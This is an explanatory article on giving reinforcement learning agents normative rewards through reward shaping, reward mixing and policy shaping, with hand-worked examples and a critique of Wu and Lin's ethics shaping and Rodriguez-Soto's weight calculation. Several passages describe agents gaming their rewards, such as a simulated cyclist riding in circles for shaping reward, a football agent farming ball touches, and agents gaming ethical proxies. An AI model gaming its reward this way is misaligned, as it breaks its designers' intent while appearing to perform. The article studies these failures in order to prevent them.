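# Adding Normative Rewards to Reinforcement Learning Agents: Reward Shaping, Reward Mixing and Policy Shaping

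## What a normative reward is and where it enters an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that earn more. Designers usually write the reward for one task, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel, and it rarely covers how to treat the people nearby. A *normative reward* is a second number that scores how well an action fits the norms of a stated group of people. Some researchers use it to change the reward from which the agent learns. Others leave that reward alone and use the normative reward to change how the agent picks its next action.

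### A clerk at a post office

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) built a small simulated post office in which stamping forms earned reward and helping customers did not. We can introduce the vocabulary with a simpler version. A robot clerk has a pile of forms and a customer at the counter. At every step, it can stamp a form for a reward of 1 or help the customer for a reward of 0.

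The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as a form on the pile or a customer waiting. The *action* is what the agent does in that state. The environment then returns a reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats. Here the reward is purely a *task reward*, a number given for progress on the job.

The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

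G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a single reward of 1 at the end of a task. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a small incentive to finish sooner.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. A *Q-value* is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the forms and customers never run out, and γ is 0.9. A clerk that always stamps collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Helping one customer and then going back to stamping brings 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The Q-values are therefore 10 for stamping and 9 for helping, so a clerk that always takes the action with the higher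 Q-value never helps anybody. The clerk has learned correctly from its rewards, and more training would only make it ignore customers more reliably.

Many agents choose less rigidly. A neural network gives each option a raw score, positive or negative, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the clerk's scores are 10 for stamping and 9 for helping, it stamps 73% of the time and helps 27% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so 1 and 0 would give the same split. In Murphy's table, scores of 4.9 and 5.1 give 45% and 55%, while 4 and 6 give 12% and 88%. If helping were replaced by kicking the counter, which also earns a reward of 0, the clerk would kick it 27% of the time, so the 27% has nothing to do with customers.

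Real tasks have too many states for a table of Q-values, so *deep* reinforcement learning uses neural networks to estimate the values instead. Two designs recur in the experiments.

A *Q-learning* agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in state s and corrects it after every step. It takes the reward it has just received, adds the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that figure:

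Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. If the clerk's estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5, one stamp raises the estimate for stamping to 0.5, a second raises it to 0.975, and with many more it approaches 10. The agent occasionally takes a random action so that it keeps discovering alternatives.

An *actor-critic* agent has two networks. The actor outputs logits, softmax turns them into probabilities, and the agent samples its action from those. The critic estimates the expected return. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate and less likely to repeat those that turn out worse. The critic corrects its estimates much as a Q-learning agent does. Someone who wants to intervene in the choice of action can therefore adjust the Q-values of a Q-learning agent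 or the logits of an actor-critic agent.

### What "normative" means

In this literature, "normative" mostly describes what a group expects, whereas in philosophy it usually marks a claim about what people ought to do. Al Nahian and colleagues use it for behaviour that conforms to the expected norms of a society, and they tie it to a specific group of people for whom those norms hold. Calling an action normative in this sense does not imply that the group is right.

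The group has to be named because norms are partly arbitrary. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes social norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which sanctions and social pressure typically keep in place. One of its examples is a survey of sharecropping in over 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but those terms differed between villages, even where soil, rainfall and the size of holdings were similar. An agent would therefore have to learn the customary share from the village, since it could not work it out from farming conditions.

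Calling conduct "ethical" is a stronger claim, that the conduct is right or good regardless of who expects it. Usage is not settled, though. Alcaraz (2026), in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, distinguishes the terms by how much compromise they permit. An agent either complies with a norm or violates it, whereas it can trade ethical considerations off against its task. This distinction fits traffic law well but fits a normative reward badly, because the agent can trade that reward off against task reward, which makes the norm negotiable from the start.

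"Safe" is a narrower term. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints, during both training and use. Its examples include torque limits on robot arms and altitude limits on drones. Unsafe behaviour need not offend anyone, as when an arm wrecks its own motor, and a robot can offend everyone in a queue by pushing in without causing any damage.

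### Points of entry

Suppose an outside source scores helping at 1 and stamping at 0. The designer still has to decide where that score enters the agent.

The most direct option is *reward shaping*, which adds an extra term F to the reward, so that the agent learns from r + F. Let F be a bonus b for helping. With b = 0.5, helping pays less than stamping and the clerk's best policy stays as it was. With b = 1.5, the best policy is to help all day and never stamp another form. The switch comes at exactly 1. A richer task would have more stopping places between those extremes, since customers eventually go home, but the example gives a fair idea of why designers find the size of a bonus awkward to set. An agent can also farm a bonus. Murphy describes a football-playing agent with extra reward for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. (One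 special form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.)

*Reward mixing* combines the task reward and the normative reward into one number, using a weighted sum or a product. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) uses both methods to combine a reward for limiting over-consumption with a reward for comfort. The sum weights them 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. An agent that scores 0.9 on consumption and 0.1 on comfort gets 0.74 from the sum but 0.09 from the product, because a good score cannot make up for a bad one in a product.

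Multiplying the task reward by a normative score only rescales rewards that already exist. The clerk's task reward for helping is 0, so the product is also 0, whatever the score. The product can make the clerk prefer helping only if stamping gets a negative score while a customer waits, which brings the reward for stamping below 0.

The weighted sum is equivalent to reward shaping, which adds a normative term to the task reward. For example, dividing 0.8 times the task reward plus 0.2 times the normative reward by 0.8 gives the task reward plus 0.25 times the normative reward. Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, so the best policy stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) therefore fixes the task's weight at 1 and leaves only one weight to choose. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*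 (2024) concludes that a weighted sum has no advantage over a single reward function. Papers that use the terms "shaping" and "mixing" therefore often differ more in vocabulary than in method.

The equivalence concerns the best policy, which a softmax agent does not follow exactly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the softmax policy with a factor that multiplies the scores, and scaling the rewards has the same effect as changing that factor. Multiplying all the clerk's rewards by 10 raises its Q-values to 100 and 90. The best policy stays the same, but the chance of helping falls from 27% to about 1 in 22,000. Two experiments with the same mixture can therefore differ just because their rewards are on different scales.

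A constraint can also act as a penalty on the reward. A designer might want the clerk to stamp as much as possible while ignoring no more than a set number of customers. Kushwaha and colleagues show that, for a fixed multiplier λ, the standard way of solving such a problem amounts to learning from r − λc, where c is the cost of a violation. In ordinary shaping the designer picks the penalty's weight, while many constrained methods adjust λ during training, raising it when violations exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below.

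*Policy shaping* changes the probabilities or Q-values from which the agent picks its action, without changing the reward. Adding 2 to the clerk's score for helping raises it from 9 to 11, while stamping stays at 10, so the clerk helps 73% of the time. The environment still gives rewards of 1 and 0, and a Q-learning clerk would still estimate stamping at 10. Removing the adjustment immediately returns the clerk to its earlier behavior.

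Policy shaping can also be short-sighted. If the customer is on the far side of the room, a bonus in the reward also gives value to walking across the room, because the discounted return includes later rewards. An adjustment that scores one action at a time would not favour a step towards the customer, because the step itself is neither polite nor rude. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* avoids this by learning a second set of Q-values for compliance with norms and adding them, with a weight, to those for the task. But Q-values are themselves sums of expected rewards, so if both sets describe the same policy, adding them is equivalent to using a weighted sum of the two rewards.

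### Where the signal comes from

A designer can derive the normative score from human behaviour, either by comparing the agent's actions with what people did or by inferring a reward from their demonstrations. Written rules can also supply the score if they state obligations and prohibitions precisely enough for a program to detect a violation. Sanctions are another source, and Leibo and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, count a behaviour as normative when a community's conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it. Al Nahian and colleagues used a trained classifier that takes a description of an action and outputs how normative it appears. Moral theories can also serve as templates. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, match duties to constraints, good outcomes to rewards, and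 virtues to lasting dispositions in the policy.

### Which framings are common

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews papers that combine the two fields. Its search of seven databases for work published before 4 January 2024 returned 605 hits. The review gives the number of papers kept as 62 in one place and 48 in another, so its counts are better read as rough proportions.

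Still, the review lists far more papers that modify the reward function (22) than papers that modify the policy (8), with some papers in both groups. The count of 8 overstates how common policy shaping is, because it includes methods that learn a policy from expert demonstrations. By type of algorithm, 14 papers use ordinary reinforcement learning, 13 use multi-objective methods, which keep several rewards separate before trading them off, and 7 infer rewards from demonstrations. Among papers that put ethics into the reward or objective, the reviewers found three approaches, which treat ethics as an additional reward, as a constraint, or as the good of a group of agents. Most of the algorithms were presented without explicitly stating whose ethics they implemented, which is a serious omission if "normative" only has meaning relative to a group.

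*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) still uses the additional-reward framing. It pairs a game's own reward with an ethical penalty of 10 for each violation, then combines the two totals into one number. Ghasemi and Crowley object that reducing several moral considerations to one number hides the trade-offs between them and encourages agents to game the proxy, and they leave open whether standard reinforcement learning can avoid doing so.

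The review by Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams shared very few test environments. The teams generally compared an ethical agent with a baseline that had no ethics, and seldom with an agent that used a different method of adding ethics. Of the review's findings, these most complicate the choice between methods.

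## Extra reward for acting as people do

Designers first used reward shaping to make agents learn faster. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent may take a long time to find it, so the designer adds small rewards along the way. These can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. In the seminar slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their account that the agent rode in circles near its starting point because this earned it reward.

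A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards never change the optimal policy for the original task. This guarantee is a problem for designers who add rewards to change how the agent behaves.

### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives the task reward plus an extra term:

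F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by entering a state with a high potential and pays when it leaves. Over a whole run from s₀ to s_T, with discounting, the extra terms add up like this:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that the policy doesn't affect the starting state, and that in an endless task the final term shrinks to 0 as long as the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy remains the best.

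For example, a courier robot in a post office might have three states: the entrance, a side aisle and the counter. From the entrance, it can push through the queue and reach the counter in one step, or go round by the aisle in two. It can also turn back from the aisle to the entrance. Reaching the counter gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. No other step gives a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Pushing through the queue is worth 10 and going round is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the best policy is to push through.

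Now suppose a designer who wants a polite robot sets the potentials at 2 for the entrance, 5 for the aisle and 0 for the counter. Pushing in earns 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 8. Going round earns 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 on the first step and 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 on the second, for a discounted total of 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7. Both returns fall by 2, the potential of the entrance, so the robot still pushes in. The table also includes a cruder alternative, a flat bonus every time the robot steps into the aisle.

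| What the robot does | Task reward only | With potentials | Flat bonus of 1.5 | Flat bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes through the queue | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Goes round by the aisle | 9 | 7 | 10.5 | 12 |
| Walks in and out of the aisle forever | 0 | −2 | 7.9 | 15.8 |

The flat bonus does change the best policy, unless it is below 1. Between 1 and about 2.1, the robot goes round politely, and above that it never delivers anything, much like the cyclist.

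The counter needs a potential of 0 because the task ends there. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping normally adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it on the next step, but a final state has no next step. A potential of −12 at the counter would lower the robot's reward on arrival by 10.8, which is more than the reward for the delivery, so the robot would do better to stay away.

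The guarantee covers more than the single best policy. Shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by the same Φ(s), so the gaps between actions and a softmax agent's action probabilities stay the same. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published as a note in 2003) shows that a Q-learning agent that receives potential-based rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. A potential is therefore an initial guess about which states are good, and experience eventually corrects it.

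This guarantee is a problem for ethics, because if the best policy for the task is to push in, no choice of potentials will stop a fully trained robot from pushing in. Potentials can't even break a tie between a rude route and an equally quick polite one, because they change the return of both routes by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that no other added term preserves the best policy in every possible environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds when the designer knows that some moves are impossible, provided the agent can choose between the moves that remain. A designer who wants ethical behaviour therefore has to give up the guarantee and add a term that changes what the agent is trying to maximise, which brings the risk in the table's last column.

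### Wu and Lin's ethics shaping

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed recording what ordinary people do and giving the agent extra reward for acting the same way on matters where people nearly all agree. They wanted to spare designers from listing every situation in which a robot might behave badly. The people need not be doing the robot's job. For example, the designer of a shopping robot could use records of people strolling through a commercial district, which are easier to collect than records of expert shoppers. The robot would still learn to shop from the task reward.

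The first step turns counts of human actions into a policy. Wu and Lin took the formula from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, who had a different situation in mind. There, a trainer watches an agent and calls some of its actions right or wrong. Let Δ(s, a) be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for action a in state s, and let C be the probability that a label is correct. If each state has exactly one best action, the probability that it is a is

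H(a | s) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s, j) over all other actions j)

The sign ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. Each label by which one action leads another multiplies the odds in favour of the leading action by C/(1 − C). Wu and Lin set C to 0.95, so a lead of one label gives odds of 19 to 1 and a lead of two gives 361 to 1.

Wu and Lin have records of what people did rather than labels, so they count each recorded action as one "right" label. They also subtract the average count in each state to imitate a trainer who sometimes says "wrong", but this doesn't affect the policy because only the differences between counts matter.

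The second step measures how far the agent's policy P is from the human policy H in the current state. The measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

D = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / H(a)]

The sum is over all actions. D is 0 when the two policies agree and grows when the agent often takes actions that are very unlikely under H. Wu and Lin calculate P by applying softmax to the agent's Q-values.

The third step decides whether the difference is an ethical matter, using a threshold τₙ close to 0 and a high threshold τₚ:

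| Situation | Extra reward for action a |
|---|---|
| People almost never do a (H(a) is below τₙ) and the agent is likelier to do it | −cₙ × D |
| People almost always do a (H(a) is above τₚ) and the agent is less likely to do it | +cₚ × D |
| Anything else | 0 |

Wu and Lin give cutting in line as an example of the first case, and ignoring a badly injured person as an example of failing to do what the second case requires. The designer picks the scale factors cₙ and cₚ.

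The courier robot can serve for a calculation by hand. At the entrance its Q-values are 10 for pushing in and 9 for going round, the same pair as the clerk's, so its chances are again 73% and 27%. Suppose the records hold two people in this state, both of whom went round. The odds are 361 to 1, so H is 0.997 for going round and 0.003 for pushing in. Then

D = 0.731 × ln(0.731 / 0.00276) + 0.269 × ln(0.269 / 0.997) = 4.08 − 0.35 = 3.73

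With both scale factors set to 1 and thresholds of 0.01 and 0.9, pushing in brings a penalty of 3.73 and going round brings a bonus of 3.73. The return for pushing in falls to 6.27 and the return for going round rises to 12.73, so the robot now earns more by being polite.

This changes because D depends on the robot's policy. As the Q-value for going round rises, P moves towards H and both the penalty and the bonus shrink. If shaping affects no other state, the estimates settle near 9 for pushing in and 10 for going round, where D is about 1. This reverses the original values, so the robot goes round. D can be at most ln 362 = 5.89, its value when the robot is certain to push in. With scale factors of 1, the bonus and penalty together can therefore outweigh a task advantage of at most about 11.8. If pushing in were worth 20 more than going round, the robot would push in regardless of the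 two people in the records. The designer still has to fit cₙ and cₚ to the size of the task's rewards.

Griffith and colleagues designed their formula to avoid turning human feedback into a reward. It multiplies the feedback policy by the agent's own policy. One of their reasons was that nobody knows how large a reward "that's right" should be. When they tuned ordinary reward shaping for comparison, it worked best with a reward of 100 per label in a small version of Pac-Man and 1 in a small version of Frogger. Wu and Lin turn the policy back into a reward, so they again have to choose its size.

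### Three experiments

Wu and Lin tested the method on SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but updates its estimates with the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the best available action. In each of three simulations, they compared SARSA with and without ethics shaping. They varied the learning rate, the discount factor and the scale factors and reported the best performance of each version, but gave no values for the scale factors or the thresholds.

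In *Grab a Milk*, a robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares from one corner to a carton of milk in the opposite corner. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step. The room also contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts the baby and moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it, but neither affects the task reward. The "human" data came from a random walk that avoided quiet babies and comforted a crying baby on a neighbouring square, following each rule with a probability of 0.95.

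The shaped agent learned to hurt fewer quiet babies and comfort more crying ones, and the extra goals did not noticeably slow its learning. Wu and Lin give the results as learning curves, averaged over 1,000 runs for the babies and 150 for the task, without a table of final counts. They also report that the agent comforted more babies than the humans did. They reasonably attribute this to the bonus in the reward, which also steers the agent towards babies several steps away. But the humans were random walkers who noticed a baby only when they were next to it, so they were easy to outdo.

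The agent also gives up little reward by acting kindly in this grid. The shortest route takes 18 steps, and 48,620 routes are equally short. Without discounting, each earns 20 − 17 = 3, so the agent needs only a very small extra reward to choose one on which it acts kindly (though potentials could not supply even that). A harder test would make acting kindly require a much longer route.

The robot's state is just its position, so it has no record of which babies it has already comforted. In principle, it could step on and off the same crying baby and collect the bonus each time. The shrinking of D probably helps, because a bonus that fades as the agent conforms is harder to exploit than a fixed one.

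In *Driving and Avoiding*, the agent drives faster than all the other cars on a multi-lane road, with badly injured cats lying in some lanes. It can move left, move right or go straight. It loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for each step of driving straight, but there is no penalty for hitting a cat. The agent's inputs are its lane and the rough distance to the nearest car and the nearest cat in its own and the neighbouring lanes. Averaged over 150 runs, the shaped agent hit significantly fewer cats, with no significant difference in total reward or collisions.

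Wu and Lin wrote the rule behind this task's human data so that the driver avoids cats first and other cars second. They say the cats stand for injured or confused people, which makes the order more reasonable. Taken literally, though, the data show drivers who would rather hit a car than a cat. The method uses this order as the human norm, and would do the same with the reverse order if the data showed it.

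In *Driving and Rescuing*, elderly people with dementia are stranded in traffic, and the agent rescues them by driving through their positions, which takes no time. This is harder than avoiding cats, because the agent can dodge a cat in several ways but can reach a stranded person only by steering towards them. The shaped agent rescued significantly more people than the unshaped agent and had about as many collisions. Its total reward was slightly lower, which Wu and Lin attribute to the extra lane changes, since each one forfeits the 0.5 reward for driving straight. This is the only one of the three experiments in which ethical conduct visibly reduced the total reward.

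### Does common mean right?

The method depends on the claim that most people behave ethically most of the time. Wu and Lin limit this claim to conduct that doesn't depend on anyone's goal, such as helping the injured, and they ask for data from people with many different goals so that the quirks of any one activity average out. Faults that people share won't average out, so if most drivers in the data speed, the agent will earn a bonus for speeding.

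Rarity is an even weaker guide to right and wrong. If only one passer-by in fifty stopped to help a stranger who had collapsed, a robot that always stopped would be penalized for doing something people almost never do. Plenty of rare actions are also harmless, but the calculation can't distinguish actions people avoid because they are wrong from actions people seldom bother to take.

The formula makes this worse because H depends on the difference between the counts, not on their proportions. Suppose that 52 of 100 people pass a pillar on the left and 48 pass it on the right. The lead of four gives odds of 19⁴, or 130,321 to 1, in favour of the left, so passing on the right counts as something people almost never do, although nearly half of them did it. The formula makes sense for Griffith and colleagues' trainer, who knows the one right answer and occasionally sends the wrong label, since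 a lead of four labels is then strong evidence, but people walking past a pillar aren't labelling anything. Using the plain frequencies, 52% and 48%, would have avoided the problem. Wu and Lin's human data in the milk grid came from a random walk, which should produce many such near-even splits. Learning there converged about as fast with shaping as without, so the damage was evidently limited, but large records of real people would contain many more of these chance leads.

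The experiments can't test the claim about human goodness because no humans took part. Wu and Lin wrote the rules, generated behaviour that mostly followed them, and checked whether the agent learned the rules. It did, which is worth knowing, but whether counts of real behaviour contain usable norms is a separate and more interesting question.

Wu and Lin have good replies to some other worries. A shaped agent takes only near-unanimous choices from people and learns the rest itself, so it doesn't copy their clumsiness as an imitating agent would. For norms that change, they suggest keeping a queue of recent observations for each state, so that a penalty disappears once people stop following the norm. They also argue that penalties during training reduce the harm an agent does while exploring, and report far fewer unethical decisions in total than unshaped agents made.

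They offer no proof that learning converges when the extra reward keeps changing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods that revise the extra term during training and finds that revision alone guarantees nothing about the best policy. The guarantee returns if the term is a difference of potentials that keeps track of each update, but that would defeat the purpose here. Even with potentials, convergence needs a separate proof. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current value estimates, multiplied by a factor η, as the potential. It proves convergence for agents with a table of values if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is 0.053 for γ = 0.9. In its tests on 40 Atari games with neural networks, an η of about 2 did best overall, far outside the proven range.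 A changing reward can evidently work well without a proof, but results from Atari games are weak evidence that it would do so in a car.

### Later objections and successors

In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) object that ethics shaping does not scale beyond hand-made features and learns from only one expert. The driving experiments support the first objection, because the agent could learn to avoid cats thanks to the "distance to the nearest cat" that Wu and Lin had built into its inputs. The method also needs counts of people's actions in each state. In a state that nobody in the data visited, every action gets the same probability, so with sensible thresholds no shaping happens. If the states were camera images, almost all of them would be missing from the data.

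The second objection is slightly inaccurate, because ethics shaping can pool records from any number of people. However, it merges them into one policy, in which a narrow majority counts as near-unanimity and the minority's views are lost. MORAL instead uses neural networks to infer a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations, and it learns how to weight those rewards from a person's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. Its demonstrations were also synthetic. In one test, they came from 50 runs of an agent trained to rescue as many people as possible. Peschl and colleagues compare ethics shaping with MORAL in a table of capabilities, but their experiments compare MORAL with a different method, which learns only from human preferences.

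Other researchers start from stated norms. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019), the designer writes a norm such as "a buyer must pay with cash", and a program checks the agent's behaviour against it to produce the reward. This removes the need to guess which regularities in human conduct are ethical, but the designer has to write the norms down, which is the work Wu and Lin hoped to avoid. Alcaraz looks for a middle way, using an algorithm that extracts norms and their possible exceptions from observed behaviour. Exceptions matter a great deal for a method based on counts, because a justified exception looks the same as an ordinary violation if the state does not record the reason for it, such as a driver taking someone to hospital.

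*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) is the most similar recent work, and it again uses extra reward terms, but without the counting. It trained two reinforcement learning agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One received only the task reward, while the other also received terms for three principles drawn from human social norms: making outcomes predictable, aligning values with the other party, and being aware of who has the advantage. The paper reports that the second agent performed about as well as a language model prompted with the same principles, while the first performed worse than its language-model counterpart.

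## Choosing a weight that makes ethical conduct optimal

Wu and Lin left the designer to choose the size of the ethical bonus and penalty. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) showed how to calculate a sufficient size. Their agent learns from the task reward plus w times an ethical reward, and their algorithm finds the value of w above which every optimal policy is ethical.

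### Two objectives and one weight

If the designer keeps the task and ethical rewards separate, each policy has two values, its expected task return and its expected ethical return. Suppose a delivery robot can follow policy A, worth (10, −4), policy B, worth (7, 0), or policy C, worth (9, −1), where each violation lowers the ethical value by 1. A weight w combines each pair into a single total, the task value plus w times the ethical value. A and C tie when 10 − 4w = 9 − w, which gives w = 1/3. C and B tie when 9 − w = 7, which gives w = 2. The robot therefore learns A if the weight is below 1/3, C if it is between 1/3 and 2, and the fully ethical B if it is above 2.

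Now add policy D, worth (8, −0.6). No other policy beats it on both counts, since A and C commit more violations and B earns less. Researchers call such a policy *Pareto-optimal*, and the set of all of them the *Pareto front*. Yet D never has the highest total:

| Policy | w = 0.2 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, −4) | **9.2** | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| B (7, 0) | 7 | 7 | **7** | **7** |
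| C (9, −1) | 8.8 | **8** | **7** | 6 |
| D (8, −0.6) | 7.9 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

D scores higher than C only if the weight is above 2.5, and higher than B only if it is below 1.67, so no weight makes D optimal. On a graph of the two values, D lies just inside the straight line from C to B, which passes through (8, −0.5). The policies that are optimal for at least one weight are the outer corners of the set of points, which form its *convex hull*, and D is not one of them.

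Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*, draw the same situation for a self-driving car that trades speed against comfort. They also discuss mixing policies at random. A robot that follows C on half its days and B on the other half averages (8, −0.5), which is better than D. But the people it meets on a C day still get C, and Deschamps and colleagues consider such mixtures unsuitable where each run has to be acceptable by itself. (Non-linear ways of combining the two values can select D.)

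This limitation matters for a designer who would settle for D, but not for one who insists on B, because a large enough weight always makes a policy with the highest possible ethical value optimal.

### How to calculate the weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) build the ethical reward in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* from two parts. One part is a set of norms that prohibit, permit or oblige actions, and the agent loses 1 for each norm it breaks. The other part scores actions from −1 to 1 by how blameworthy or praiseworthy they are. The agent receives a praiseworthy action's score as a reward and 0 for any other action, including those that are blameworthy but permitted. They wanted to make room for acts such as charity, which are good but not obligatory.

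A policy π is *ethical* in their sense if it meets two requirements:

V_N(π) = 0 and V_E(π) = the highest V_E of any policy

V_N is the expected return from the penalties, and V_E is the expected return from the praise. An *ethical-optimal* policy has the highest task value among all ethical policies.

This definition is stricter than it looks because it makes optional good deeds compulsory. If the post office clerk earned praise for each customer it helped, its only ethical policy would be to help all day. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that the definition can seem too restrictive, but they defend it as necessary to guarantee ethical conduct.

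The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the convex hull. An existing method, Convex Hull Value Iteration, plans for all weights at once. It only has to cover cases where the task has weight 1 and both ethical parts share the weight w.
2. Find the policy on the hull with the highest ethical value, and the runner-up.
3. Find the weight at which their totals tie, and use anything slightly larger.

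In the robot example, the two policies, B and C, tie at a weight of 2, so a weight of 2.1 is enough. The full algorithm repeats the comparison for every starting state.

If an unethical policy earns Δ more than B on the task and δ less on ethics, B has the higher combined reward once the weight w exceeds Δ/δ. That ratio is 3/4 for A, 2 for C and 1/0.6 = 1.67 for D. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many fixed policies, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any w above it is large enough.

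The guarantee also requires that at least one ethical policy exists, meaning one that avoids every violation and also earns the most praise. No such policy exists if a good deed requires a violation, as when a driver can get an injured person to hospital in time only by speeding. Since the penalty and the praise share the same weight w, a good deed worth 1 cancels a violation worth −1 however large w is. The condition also fails if chance events can force even the most careful agent to commit a violation.

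Finally, the agent must find the best policy. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) stresses that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the combined reward, which is the main practical advantage. The agent can still break norms while it learns, though, because the guarantee covers only the final policy.

Preventing rare violations can also require a very large weight. A policy worth (9, −0.001), which breaks a norm about once in a thousand runs, scores lower than B only if the weight is above 2,000. At that weight, the penalty for a single violation is as large as the reward for hundreds of deliveries, and a neural network may struggle to learn the task because the task reward is so small by comparison.

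The procedure is also somewhat circular, because the algorithm has already found the ethical-optimal policy by the second step. A designer who controls the agent could install that policy directly. The weight is more useful to someone who controls only the environment and wants other people's agents to learn good conduct there.

### The Public Civility Game

Both papers test the method on one small grid. Two agents travel from home to work, and garbage blocks the path of the one on the left. It can throw the garbage aside, which hurts the other agent if it is standing there, or take the garbage to a bin, which takes longer. The other agent follows a fixed routine, except that in the 2022 description it has a 50% chance of standing still at the start. The learning agent gets 20 at its destination and −1 at every other step. In the 2022 version the ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other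 agent and 1 for using the bin. The convex hull has three policies:

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: avoids hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical: takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last threshold comes from 0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w, so w = 7, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose 7.1.

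These values can be reproduced by hand with the discount factor of 0.7 used in training. The unethical policy's 4.67 matches an agent that arrives on its fourth step: −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67. The ethical policy's 0.59 matches arrival on the sixth step, and its 0.24 is the discounted value of a reward of 1 on the fifth step. Acting civilly therefore takes two more steps. The weight must be as high as 7 partly because discounting reduces the reward for a good deed on the fifth step to about a quarter of its value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same three routes, a weight of about 3.6 would be enough.

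The weight also depends on the scale of the ethical rewards. In the 2021 version these rewards were −10 and 10 instead of −1 and 1, and the threshold was 0.7 instead of 7. The 2022 paper uses the new scale, but its account of the training run gives a weight of 0.71 and a final ethical value of 2.4, which belong to the old one. On the new scale, a weight of 0.71 would give the unethical policy a total of 4.3 and the ethical policy 0.8, so the agent would learn to throw garbage at people.

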